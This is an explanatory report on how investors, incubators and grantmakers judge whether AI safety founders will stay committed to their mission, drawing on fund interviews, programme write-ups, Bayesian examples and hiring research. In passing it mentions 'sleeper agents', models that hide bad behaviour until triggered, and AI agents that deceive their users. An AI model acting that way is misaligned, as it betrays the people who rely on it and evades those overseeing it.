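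Nisli (2026), on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, says founder optimism becomes securities fraud when the AI label is fabricated. Safety has no equally clear boundary. These SEC cases were about whether the technology worked as described, or whether the customers and revenue were real. The case closest to safety came from Texas, where the attorney general accused Pieces Technologies of misleading hospitals by advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The company settled in September 2024 and paid no penalty.

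A regulator could challenge Pieces because it had published a number. It would be much harder to prove that a founder lied by saying "we make advanced AI go well". Investors can therefore discourage false safety claims by asking for specific facts in writing, such as how many employees do safety research, whether any customer uses the product to train models, and how often the monitor misses a known attack. A founder who misstates those facts to raise money takes a legal risk that a vague statement of purpose doesn't carry.

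Consumer protection law may reach safety claims more directly. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October, and each was more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). A person familiar with the investigation told Axios that they covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The subpoenas are requests for evidence and do not mean the FTC has found that either company broke the law.

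The same person expected the FTC to send demands to other AI organisations later, but didn't name any. A startup that tests models for the labs could plausibly be one of them, and investigators could then compare its internal test results with its advertising. An investor can ask to make the same comparison before any investigation.

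## How do mission-focused investors choose founders in practice?

Mission-focused investors have published a lot about the companies they want to fund but much less about how they judge founders. When they describe the founders they want, they mostly describe skill. Few explain how they test motive, and the investor who explains this most fully worries that discussing it will help founders fake the right motives.

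### Halcyon starts with the person

Mike McCormick left the venture firm GPV in 2022 to make grants in AI safety and biosecurity. He then started Halcyon Futures as a nonprofit and later added a venture fund. In an October 2025 interview on The Delphi Podcast, *Mike McCormick*, he said Halcyon had helped start 16 organisations and companies in two years and helped them raise about $250 million.

Halcyon's nonprofit looks for people who have founded companies or held senior jobs, and helps them move into AI safety. Eric Ho was running the recruiting company RippleMatch when he became worried about AGI. Halcyon's McCormick offered grants to Ho and RippleMatch's head of AI, and asked Ho whether he would quit if he got one. Ho said yes, talked to his board and left. Halcyon introduced the pair to AI researchers and other founders at a retreat, and they decided to work on interpretability. They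 started Goodfire, and Halcyon invested in its seed round.

McCormick said that a quarter to a third of the fund's investments begin this way, and that he gets to know these founders for over a year before investing. He meets the other companies when they are already raising money, sometimes with rival offers and a 48-hour deadline. A year gives an investor far more evidence about a founder than a pitch does. But Halcyon chose Ho before there was a company to assess, so however well it judged his character, it couldn't have known from that whether training models on interpretability would be a good idea.

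McCormick looks for two things in a founder. One is "founder-market fit", a reason this person would succeed where twenty others with the same idea would not. This is a test of skill that any venture investor might apply. He gave the example of a company building data centres secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. A 25-year-old former Google product manager would interest him much less than someone who had spent twenty years protecting infrastructure for US intelligence.

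McCormick also considers motive. He wants to know whether a founder is trying to build the next billion-dollar company or sees the problem as a life's work. He said that good founders are "kind of good at faking it sometimes", which is why he hesitates to describe his fund's thesis in public. He therefore also looks at what founders have done, and likes those who have made "expensive choices", such as leaving an easy and prestigious career. He also likes founders who take a real interest in how their company will be governed.

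An investor can check whether someone gave up a good job, but this is weaker evidence of commitment to safety than it used to be. In 2022, leaving a venture partnership for AI safety meant earning less, with little prospect of making up the difference. By late 2026, Goodfire had reportedly turned down $5 billion and Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars, so an ambitious person with no interest in safety might make the same move. When someone made the move therefore matters as much as how much they gave up. Halcyon's grants also reduce the financial sacrifice, though McCormick said most people it works with don't get one and come mainly for the network.

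When the interviewer asked McCormick how he spots a founder who isn't what they seem, he said that "a lot of time it's just like the vibe". He is put off by constant name-dropping and by people who are always selling and never exploring an idea with him. One founder told him every week for six weeks that the funding round would close the following week. This is much better evidence than the other examples because the founder repeated a claim after it had proved false. Name-dropping may only mean that a founder is nervous. The interviewer raised this problem, and McCormick advised such founders to find good mentors, which might help them make a better impression without changing their motives.

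McCormick makes the final decision alone. At his old firm, he said, about 20% of the work on a deal was winning over the chief executive and 80% was winning over the investment committee. He can now back founders a committee would find too strange, but nobody can overrule him if a founder has charmed him. He consults an advisory board that includes people working on alignment at Anthropic and security at Google DeepMind.

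### What other funds have published

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. In *Accelerating Safely*, he describes the fund as open on domain but "very selective on people and ideas". He doesn't explain what he selects people for. The companies he would like to see include makers of tools for aligning models, forecasting software and tools for negotiating trade deals. TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund* quotes him as wanting startups "whose primary objective is safe AI", very broadly defined. He said he wouldn't back fully autonomous weapons, for example.

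The fund invests $100,000 through a SAFE with a $10 million cap, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. The cap is the highest valuation at which the money converts into shares, so the fund gets at least about 1% of the company before later rounds dilute it. Ralston also holds weekly office hours with each founder, so he would see a change of direction early, but a 1% stake gives him little power to prevent one.

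Ralston may put less weight on a founder's motives than McCormick does. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that investors who back safety startups "are chasing returns", and that wider use of AI will follow as a side effect. He compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that companies pay for because they can't operate without it. If customers pay for safety, a founder who only wants to get rich will keep providing it. But Ralston also writes that purely profit-driven solutions probably won't fix some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems. A company working on those dangers depends much more on its founder's motives, and neither his essay nor McCormick's offers a way to test them.

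Juniper Ventures invests in AI assurance, by which it means everything from secure hardware to audits and insurance. It also mentors fellows at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In its mentor listing, MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, the fund asks for deep knowledge of a field and an idea that seems obvious but nobody has built. It wants people who are "incredibly ambitious about technical AI safety", and considers judgment and independence more important than experience. Apart from the reference to safety, an ordinary software investor could use the same criteria. Juniper lists them for fellows, not for investments, but it hopes that some fellows will found companies.

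The assurance company DNV put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund after the two had worked together for six months. The fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs. In its announcement, DNV praises Juniper's focus and team but gives no criteria for choosing founders.

Halcyon also mentors MATS fellows, and its listing, MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, is again mostly about skill. Halcyon asks for technical ability, experience of building a product and "openness to iterating, pivoting, and failure". Investors value founders who readily drop a bad product because first ideas are usually wrong. A mission-focused investor also needs them to keep the mission when they change course, and a general enthusiasm for pivoting doesn't show whether they will.

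Two other funds have even less on the public record about how they pick founders:

- **Lionheart Ventures** backs companies in AI and mental health. St Anne's College's *Lionheart Ventures*, a notice from the Oxford college where its founder studied, describes it as investing in "exceptional, ethical founders". The notice gives no procedure for finding out who is ethical.
- **Macroscopic Ventures** is a nonprofit that gave about $30 million in grants in 2025 and invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists unusually specific aims, including preventing conflict and stopping malevolent people from misusing AI. It contains no criteria for founders.

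McCormick's fear of coaching founders is a reasonable excuse for some of this silence, because founders can prepare for questions such as "why do you care about safety?" But investors could still disclose how they check a founder's past. If an investor publicly said that it asks every founder for last year's slide deck, founders still couldn't change what was in it.

### Programmes that pick founders before there is a company

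Catalyze Impact, which runs a London programme for people who want to start AI safety organisations, states its test of motive more openly than any of the funds. In its original funding proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, it wanted every participant to be "ambitiously altruistic, value-aligned, easy to work with". Technical applicants also needed a good record in research or engineering and a promising plan. Catalyze would shortlist the plans, then ask a panel of experts with different views to help it judge whether each had a clear path to impact and could grow.

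The proposal also listed ways the programme could fail. One was accidentally creating organisations that sped up capabilities work more than safety work, which Catalyze thought unlikely. To reduce the risk, it planned to select people for their values, help them write a charter that made mission drift legally harder, and help them vet investors and board members. The proposal did not describe how Catalyze would assess people's values.

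Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* is more specific about the people it wanted. They should believe that preventing severely negative outcomes from AI is a priority, and be willing to change course when they learn something new. The programme began online, where participants worked on joint projects to find out whether they would make good co-founders. Before inviting each pair to London, Catalyze assessed them again, mainly on whether they could build an organisation together. This second assessment was sensible because staff had by then seen the participants work as well as heard them talk.

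Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze Impact's first cohort, and founders could choose a nonprofit or for-profit form. One was Coordinal Research, whose founder later asked other people in AI safety which startups do more good than harm. Another, Luthien, is turning research on controlling untrusted AI systems into a product, and raised nearly $190,000 within two months. At the end of the London phase, 85% of participants rated the programme as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with their time. That is a good result for a training programme, but it doesn't measure whether Catalyze picked the right people.

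BlueDot did little screening of its first group, seven people it invited to a five-day course that it turned into an incubator on the first day. It wrote afterwards that it was clear by then that none of them would start something together, and that it should have used interviews and writing samples. Two participants arrived wanting to sell AI agents and left with a plan to stop "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behaviour until something triggers it. BlueDot counted this as a success, but an investor should be more cautious, because five days is long enough either to change your mind or to learn what a safety funder likes to hear.

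BlueDot recruited for its second Incubator Week from people who had already taken its courses. *Announcing Incubator Week v2* asked for "strong buildery energy", clear thinking about problems and a focus on reducing AI risk. It also announced that BlueDot had given £50,000 to Exona, a startup that came from the first group and prices the risk of AI models. BlueDot planned to filter applicants by how well they described a problem and then interview them. This is better than a CV for finding people who understand AI risk, but applicants can understand the risk without caring about it.

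People now apply to BlueDot's *Incubator Week* with a friend or an existing co-founder, and BlueDot offers successful pairs up to $200,000 in grants within two weeks of their pitch. An earlier version paid in stages, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, with $5,000 on the spot and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress. Staged payments limit what a funder loses on a bad choice, but two weeks of progress mostly shows that a team can work quickly. BlueDot thinks a nonprofit is often the best form for AI safety work, and that the incentives to do good and to grow a business align well only "in rare cases".

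Seldon Labs is a for-profit accelerator for AI security startups. It admitted its first group by invitation only. An early application page, *Build the Future of AI Safety*, describes a review by its technical and investment teams, who look at both safety impact and commercial prospects. Seldon also tries to protect the mission after admission. It reports that it helped startups re-register as public benefit corporations and blocked a "predatory investor" who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. Nobody can check that figure, which seems to be a guess. But keeping bad investors away from good founders may protect a startup's mission as much as careful selection does, and few of the other programmes mention it.

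Seldon also warns its backers that some companies may drift away from safety-critical problems. The result would then be "several competent teams" making security-related tools with less impact. This warning is candid, but Seldon assumes that companies that drift would only be less useful, not harmful.

Outside AI safety, Charity Entrepreneurship has described how it selects people to found charities in much more detail than any of the AI safety programmes. Applicants fill in a form and spend about three hours on a test task in which they compare career options. They then record a 30-minute interview, complete another test task and have an hour-long interview about their behaviour and how they use evidence. The career task may reveal something about motive, because applicants have to explain which trade-offs they would make.

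### Two grantmakers that set limits

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has invited founders to propose new organisations that would directly reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its funding ranges from $200,000 for exploring an idea to $200 million or more for a large organisation. Coefficient Giving says in its answers to applicants' questions that it is open to funding a company if the work fits Coefficient Giving's mission and has a charitable purpose. It doesn't expect to fund any for-profit that isn't a public benefit corporation. It can also pass strong applications, with the founder's consent, to investors who care about safety.

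The qualities it lists are mostly skills, such as building secure systems or finding talented people. It also calls for founders who can "ruthlessly prioritize impact", and warns that revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about, so it expects them to have a clear theory of change. A founder may still abandon that theory for a better-paying customer, but a funder who has it in writing can at least notice.

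The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which makes grants rather than buying shares, is more explicit about what it wants to avoid. It explains in *Our grantmaking process* that a venture investor usually can't do worse than lose the investment, whereas a bad grant can cause harm. It tries to screen out work that could significantly speed up AI, or that could easily contribute to the safety-washing of dangerous AI and so make people complacent. This policy applies even to sincere founders, because their research can still make a dangerous product look safe.

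One of the fund's managers studies each application and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers read that assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Negative scores let a manager record that a project would do harm.

But averaging weakens that protection. Suppose three managers give a project +5 and a fourth, who thinks it would help labs safety-wash, gives it -4. The average is 2.75, so the grant passes if the threshold is 2.5. The managers might well discuss such a strong objection first, but the published rule doesn't require them to. The other managers also read the first manager's assessment before scoring, so a mistake in it can affect everyone's score. Outside reviewers check approved grants, mainly for legal problems, and approve almost all of them.

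### One application from start to finish

The steps below follow two hypothetical engineers who want to sell software that detects when an AI agent deceives its user. No single funder would put them through every step, but each step except the reference check comes from at least one funder's description of its own process.

| Step | What funders describe | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding founders | Catalyze Impact headhunts and attends conferences; BlueDot recruits from its courses | Skill, and interest in the subject |
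| First filter | Coefficient Giving automatically removes proposals that are off-topic or that seem to be written by AI | Subject only |
| Written plan | Catalyze Impact asks a panel of experts; ARM Fund looks for a theory of change | Quality of the plan |
| Interview | McCormick asks what drives the founder | Motive, but mostly through words |
| References | No procedure described | Could test motive and skill |
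| Working together | Five days at BlueDot, months at Catalyze Impact, over a year for some Halcyon founders | Skill and teamwork, and motive if it lasts long enough |
| Decision | McCormick decides alone; ARM Fund managers average their scores | Nothing new |

Suppose the engineers don't care about safety but have noticed that safety funders are generous. They take a course and learn to write a good problem statement. Their product is on topic, so they pass the first filter, and the expert panel likes their plan because it is good. In the interview, they say they lose sleep over deceptive AI. They then spend a week with people who talk about catastrophe over lunch, but nobody there tests their commitment by offering them a large contract to work on something else.

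Investors could identify founders who only claim to care about safety by checking their past and watching them work long enough to see their priorities. McCormick's interviewer pointed out that an investor can check a founder's past choices more easily than founder-market fit. A former colleague, for example, could tell an investor whether a founder had ever mentioned AI deception before starting to raise money. But neither McCormick nor the other funders have described whom they call, what they ask, or how often a call has changed a decision.

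A committed pair of founders could also fail the screening if they have taken no course, know nobody in AI safety and describe their work in the ordinary language of software testing. Several of the steps reward people who already know the field's vocabulary. Halcyon was partly an attempt to fix this, because McCormick had seen experienced executives arrive at safety conferences, find a room of 23-year-olds and drift away.

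### What impact investors say yes to

The best evidence on how investors weigh a founder's sincerity comes from impact investing, which seeks a social benefit as well as a financial return. Block, Hirschmann and Fisch (2021), in *Which criteria matter when impact investors screen social enterprises?*, chose seven criteria based on earlier research and interviews with 12 experienced investors. They then ran a choice experiment with 179 impact investors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, about 16% of the 1,129 people they had invited.

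Each investor made 14 choices between two invented social enterprises shown side by side. The descriptions gave a level for each criterion, such as low, medium or high financial sustainability. Two of the choices were the same for everyone, to check consistency, and a computer randomly varied the levels in the other 12. Making investors choose helps show which criteria matter more to them, whereas if asked directly they could claim that everything matters.

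Block and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each level changed the odds that an investor would choose a company. The regression gives these effects as logarithms of odds, or log-odds.

| Criterion | Change in log-odds, lowest to highest level | Share of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of the founding team | 1.804 | 25.66% |
| Importance of the problem | 1.684 | 23.95% |
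| Financial sustainability | 1.185 | 16.86% |
| Scalability | 0.999 | 14.21% |
| Proof of concept | 0.684 | 9.73% |
| Degree of innovation | 0.578 | 8.22% |
| Professional background (social compared with business) | 0.096 | 1.37% |

Authenticity accounts for 25.66% of the seven effects combined (1.804 of 7.030). Raising a team from low to high authenticity multiplied its odds of being chosen by about six, and about three quarters of that effect came from the step from low to medium. These investors seem to have cared more about avoiding founders who looked insincere than about finding the most sincere ones.

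Investors who gave donations put more weight on the importance of the problem, and less on financial sustainability, than those who lent money or bought shares. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much weight they put on authenticity. So wanting a financial return doesn't seem to make impact investors care less about who the founders are, though only 67 of the 179 investors bought shares.

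The very small figure for professional background comes from comparing teams from technical, business and social fields, and doesn't measure anyone's ability. An investor who ignored a founder's field might still care a great deal, as McCormick does, whether that founder had spent twenty years protecting secure systems.

Authenticity is also an imperfect measure of mission commitment. Block and colleagues described it to investors as the founders' "authenticity or credibility", and understood it as how credible a team was in solving a particular social problem. Investors who chose the more authentic team may have been rewarding sincerity, competence or both. Mission commitment is narrower, since a founder can be credible at a first meeting and still give up safety work when a customer offers enough money.

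The companies were also hypothetical, so investors lost no money by choosing badly. They took an average of 23 seconds over each choice, which may be realistic for a first look at a pile of business plans but is very different from deciding to invest after months of meetings.

Most importantly, the descriptions in the experiment labelled each team's authenticity as low, medium or high, so investors didn't have to judge it themselves, which is the part they find hardest. Real founders come without labels and have every reason to seem authentic. The results therefore show that impact investors value authenticity, but not whether they can recognise it. To test that, researchers could show investors old recordings of pitches by founders whose later conduct is known, and compare the investors' ratings of each founder's commitment with what the founder went on to do.

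## What do a founder's research record and community ties predict?

Block and colleagues told the investors in their experiment how authentic each team was. Outside an experiment, investors have to judge this from a founder's CV, publications, a few mutual acquaintances and whatever former colleagues are willing to say. These sources all help predict whether a founder will keep working on safety, but often less than they appear to, and the information in several of them may come from the same few people.

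### How far one signal should move an investor

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose an investor gives a founder a 60% chance of staying on mission, then learns that the founder has published safety research. Suppose 80% of founders who stay have such a record, as do 50% of those who leave. Out of 1,000 similar founders, 600 will stay, and 480 of them will have the record. The other 400 will leave, and 200 of them will have it too. So 480 of the 680 founders with a research record stay, which raises the investor's estimate to 71%.

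The calculation is quicker using odds, where a 60% chance is 1.5 to 1. The record is 1.6 times as common among founders who stay as among those who don't (80 divided by 50), so the odds become 2.4 to 1. A second signal of equal strength would raise them to 3.84 to 1, or 79%. Getting past 90% would take four such signals in total.

This only works if the signals are independent both among founders who stay and among founders who leave, meaning that within each group, founders with one signal are no more likely than the rest to have the other. If the new signal just repeats the old one, as when a referee knows the founder only through their papers, the chance stays at 71%. If there is a 50% chance that the new signal is a repeat, the figure rises to 74%.

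Finding a rare signal can raise an investor's confidence more than finding a common one. Perhaps 30% of founders who stay committed to safety have already turned down a large contract because it was bad for safety, compared with only 3% of those who don't. Finding such a refusal would raise the chance that a founder stays committed from 60% to 94%. Not finding one would lower it only to 52%, because most committed founders have never had such an offer. Not finding a research record would lower it more, from 60% to 37.5%.

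All these percentages are invented, but they show why it helps to ask how often any impressive fact about a founder would also be true of founders who later left.

### Published research and years in the field

Published research is one of the easier things to check. An investor with technical help can read the papers, see whether the results held up and ask the co-authors who did what. A good record shows that the founder understands the problem and can finish difficult work.

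Some people would treat experience as close to a requirement for a founding team. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, struggles to think of a safety organisation that has gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. He argues that founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with nobody to defer to and little feedback when they get it wrong. He was replying to *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay by Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS.

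Another reader asked whether Apollo Research had anyone like that when it started. Kidd named its chief operating officer, who joined soon afterwards, but someone else found no AI safety experience on that person's LinkedIn profile. Kidd also pointed out that Nanda himself had relatively few papers when MATS first approached him to be a mentor. So a thin record is a reason to look harder at a founder's judgement, but it shouldn't rule the founder out.

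Habryka wants founders who have written publicly about what they think the problem is, so that others can judge their thinking. He has seen the best organisations come from such people. But he added: "Even this isn't a great predictor. I don't really know what is."

A research record is much weaker evidence of motive. Kidd complains that AI safety researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than people who start organisations. If he is right, an ambitious person with no special concern about AI would publish safety papers too. One MATS mentor cares more that technical researchers want to understand deeply how intelligence works than that they worry about extinction. That may be a good way to choose researchers, but a founder motivated mainly by curiosity could follow an interesting problem into capabilities work.

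The same mentor spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety and produced only a few blog posts. Someone who spent those months on a benchmark paper would look more committed on a CV.

A founder's years in AI safety are better evidence of motive if they came before the large increase in funding. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Habryka, Austin Chen passed on a rumour that safety-minded donors might give about $100 million that year and $10 billion the next. Habryka thought the $10 billion figure was plausible. He also described founders who don't care about impact but would happily get rich by serving newly wealthy Anthropic staff.

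A founder who entered AI safety in 2018 can't have been chasing that money. One who entered in 2026 might be, or might have been too young to start sooner, so an investor who counts years in the field will undervalue young founders. Years in the field also don't show how a founder would respond to a first large offer, because someone who spent a decade in a badly paid area of research may never have had to turn one down.

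### Sacrifices and public positions

Giving up income distinguishes committed founders only when an uncommitted person would have kept it. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is an unusually clear example. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, whereas a person who cared only about money would have signed. OpenAI later said it would not take anyone's shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

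Most founders' sacrifices are harder to interpret. A pay cut is a small sacrifice for someone who already holds several million dollars of Anthropic stock. Founders can also easily exaggerate what they gave up, since nobody keeps a record of the job offers other people turn down. An investor can ask what the founder expected to earn at the time, what the alternative was, and who else knew about it.

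Taking a public position can hurt a founder only with an audience that dislikes it. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a technology writer's view of Silicon Valley, calls "doomer" the "lowest-status label" there. A founder who warned about catastrophe while raising money from ordinary venture funds was probably hurt by it. The same warning in an application to a safety fund carries no such risk and may even help. Telling a safety funder in writing that its favourite research agenda was a waste of money would be better evidence of commitment.

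A founder can also keep the same views after the work ends, as Connor Leahy did at Conjecture. An investor who tracked only his public statements would have seen no change.

### The case for trusting community ties

Many people in AI safety know each other from shared offices, courses, forums and houses. An investor in this community can learn things about a founder that no CV contains. The best argument for using these ties is that people have observed one another for a long time. Habryka told Chen that a rich donor has almost no safe way to give a fortune to a stranger. He thinks the only solution is to choose someone the donor already has a very strong relationship with.

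Founders seeking investment may exaggerate their commitment to safety. Friends who have known a founder for five years have seen them make decisions when no investment was at stake, and good conduct is hard to fake for that long. These friends may know whether the founder admits mistakes and whether they ever dropped a project because it looked harmful.

The other argument is that a founder who abandons safety work may damage their reputation and lose friends, recruits and later funding. This threat is real, but it didn't stop Mechanize. One of its founders has reported that a prominent member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, publicly called him a "sellout and traitor".

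A founder's reputation in the community also becomes less of a restraint as the company grows. Anthropic's leaders had close links with effective altruism when the company was small and recruiting. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has since said that she doesn't identify with the term, which seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". A founder with billions of dollars and thousands of applicants depends less on the community's approval. Reputation therefore restrains founders most in the early years, when there is less harm to prevent.

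### The case against

Friends tend to make the same mistakes. If everyone in a founder's circle overrates one approach to safety, five endorsements of the founder's plan give an investor no more evidence than one would. Many well-informed people once shared the mistaken impression that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier.

Community members may also disagree about whether a founder was ever one of them. *You Better Mechanize*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects some of the argument that followed Mechanize's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the company's three founders, disputed that they had been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but never seemed strongly in favour of it. Habryka thought they had clearly expressed safety priorities online. An investor who had called Lin and Habryka a year earlier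 might have got quite different references.

Habryka has warned that concern about powerful AI can also turn into a way to profit from it. One person who replied to Kidd had seen this happen. From 2018 to 2020, they helped at recruiting workshops run with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The participant they most clearly influenced had seemed uninterested at first, then decided to work on AI safety, and a few months later quit their job to do capabilities work at OpenAI.

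Kidd thinks such cases are rare. He knew of only two companies from the safety community that sell training data or environments to the labs, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. But many of those 150 are nonprofits, so the comparison is weak evidence of what founders do when they can get rich. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

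An investor can infer little about a founder's commitment to safety from participation in MATS. Habryka claimed that half the participants in recent programmes couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagrees. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth programmes said that most people in the eighth were very concerned about the risk, but a few had apparently never thought about it.

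Kidd accepts that more and more mentors mainly want people who can run machine-learning experiments, and he thinks this is good. For an investor, a place at MATS has therefore become better evidence of technical skill than of concern about AI.

### When three endorsements are one

Esben Kran founded Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and chairs its board. He also founded Seldon Labs and is platform partner at Juniper Ventures, according to Juniper's mentor listing at MATS.

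Suppose a founder did research at Apart, went through Seldon's programme and then raised money from Juniper, so that three organisations appear to have vouched for them. If the three judgements were independent and each was as strong a piece of evidence as the research record in the earlier example, the chance that the founder stays on mission would rise from 60% to 86%. If all three rest on one person's good opinion, it should rise only to 71%.

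Nothing suggests that Kran does anything improper, and a platform partner usually supports a fund's companies instead of choosing them. Overlap like this is normal in a young field. Lysander Mawby, for example, who co-wrote *AI safety needs startups*, attended BlueDot's first Incubator Week and then helped run the next two. People in that position know a great deal about founders, but an outsider may mistakenly treat their opinions as independent of one another.

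An investor can ask each endorser what they saw themselves, when, and who first told them about the founder. If two endorsers describe the same dinner, their accounts count as one observation. The investor can also look for someone whose job, funding and friendships don't depend on the other endorsers, such as a customer, or a manager from before the founder joined the field.

An investor's endorsement can also influence later recruits and investors. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, analysed an experiment in which a startup jobs site randomly told some job seekers that a company had a top-tier investor. The same company attracted significantly more interest when people saw this, and the effect was stronger for younger companies. A mission-focused investor's name might similarly reassure safety-minded recruits. A later investor could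 then easily mistake the first investment and the staff it attracted for two independent signs of the founder's commitment.

### Founders learn what investors reward

A measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the earlier example, half of the founders who leave had published safety research. If founders learn that investors look for such research, that share might rise to 75%. A publication record would then raise the estimated chance that a founder stays from 60% to only 62%, even though each CV would look as good as before.

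Habryka thinks growth in the field makes this much worse. In his reply to Kidd, he argued that people who fail to get in stay around and learn to look like suitable candidates, because they believe they deserve the money or the place. In the worst case, he argued, whole groups work to weaken the field's judgement. He compared this to Akerlof's market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad.

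Kidd answered that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants and that MATS had raised its standards with every programme. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings and coding scores rose. Habryka replied that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, because more people are competing to look good. He is right that the rate can't settle the matter. The higher coding scores do show real improvement, since coding skill is hard to fake, but nobody had disputed that applicants were getting better at coding.

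Another commenter pointed out that investment banks and trading firms also attract many applicants who study the selection criteria, and still seem to hire well. But a trading firm finds out fairly soon whether a new trader makes money. An investor may wait years to learn whether a founder was committed, and by then has chosen many other founders the same way.

The former participant in two MATS programmes suggested testing founders, without internet access, on basic questions such as why training might give an AI a drive to seek power. They also suggested putting "AI could kill literally everyone" on the website to put off people who only wanted a line on their CV. The test would catch founders who haven't done the reading, but not a determined pretender who has. The blunt wording might deter people who find it embarrassing, but probably not anyone who wants the money enough. Messages a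 founder wrote to friends before needing an investor are less likely to have been prepared to impress one.

### Do worried people make good founders?

Kidd argues that a founder's temperament is "somewhat anti-natural" to concern about AI. He says people who worry about catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and interested in theory, while venture capitalists like people who take risks and ship products quickly. He therefore wants the field to do more to attract and support founders. He calls his essay a set of "hot takes" and admits a conflict of interest, since he founded a safety organisation. He gives no measurements of either trait.

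If he is right, the qualities that make a pitch convincing are slightly less common among the founders who care most about safety, so an investor who rewards confidence would tend to pick less worried founders without noticing.

One reader replied that safety founders should be risk-averse. An ordinary venture investor can put $1 million into each of ten companies, lose nine of the investments and still make a large profit if the tenth returns $30 million. But a safety company can cause harm, not just fail, as the ARM Fund warns about grants, and the harm may be as large as the good another company does. So there is no particular reason to expect a portfolio of daring founders to do more good than harm.

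The same reader mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky step alone, the one who takes it is usually the one who most underestimates the danger. If nineteen people decide not to build a tool because it would be too useful to capabilities researchers, and a twentieth disagrees and builds it, the investor meets only the twentieth. Venture investors make this more likely by favoring founders who ignore the consensus.

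Kidd thinks most safety startups could hardly do serious harm, given how much money is already going into advancing AI. His exceptions are a new frontier lab, a toxic advocacy group and perhaps companies like Mechanize. His view is plausible for a small tool with a few customers, but less reassuring for a company whose investors are funding it in the hope that it will grow.

The two sides may mean different risks. A founder can be bold about leaving a job or launching an unfinished product and still be very careful about who gets to use it. An investor might ask whether the founder has ever dropped an idea because it could have done harm, and what it would have earned. A founder who has never done so may not have looked for possible harms.

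Kidd also suggests pairing technical people with strong operators, which could put a careful founder and a bold one in the same company. The investor should then find out who prevails when they disagree. If the careful co-founder owns 10% of the shares and the bold one owns 50%, the bold one may decide the important questions.

### What studies of hiring and investing show

Employers have tested their selection methods far more thoroughly than investors have. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined existing reviews of how well each method predicts job performance, and found considerably weaker links than researchers had thought. The table uses figures from its 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. A correlation of 0 means that a method predicts nothing, and 1 means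 that it predicts perfectly. The last column converts the revised correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants turns out to be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across settings | Better scorer is better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
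| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers in the same way. An unstructured interview is an ordinary conversation, much like a first meeting between a founder and an investor. It is only slightly better than a coin toss at picking the stronger of two people, and comparing their years of experience is worse still. Investors could easily improve on it by asking every founder to describe a time when they gave something up for safety, and scoring the answers before discussing them.

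The older estimates were too high because researchers overcorrected for a real problem. Employers see how well the people they hired perform, but not the people they rejected, and this can make a useful test look weaker than it is. Researchers had measured the size of this effect in studies of applicants, then applied the correction to all studies, even though about 80% of them tested people already in the job, where the effect is usually small. Investors can easily make the opposite mistake and ignore the effect. They see only the founders they backed, so even if none of those founders drifted, they wouldn't know whether the ones they turned away would have.

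All of these figures concern job performance. A founder can score well on every test, do the job very well and still take the company in a direction its first backer never wanted. Even the figure for integrity tests, which cover honesty and attitudes to rules, is a correlation with job performance, not with keeping to a mission.

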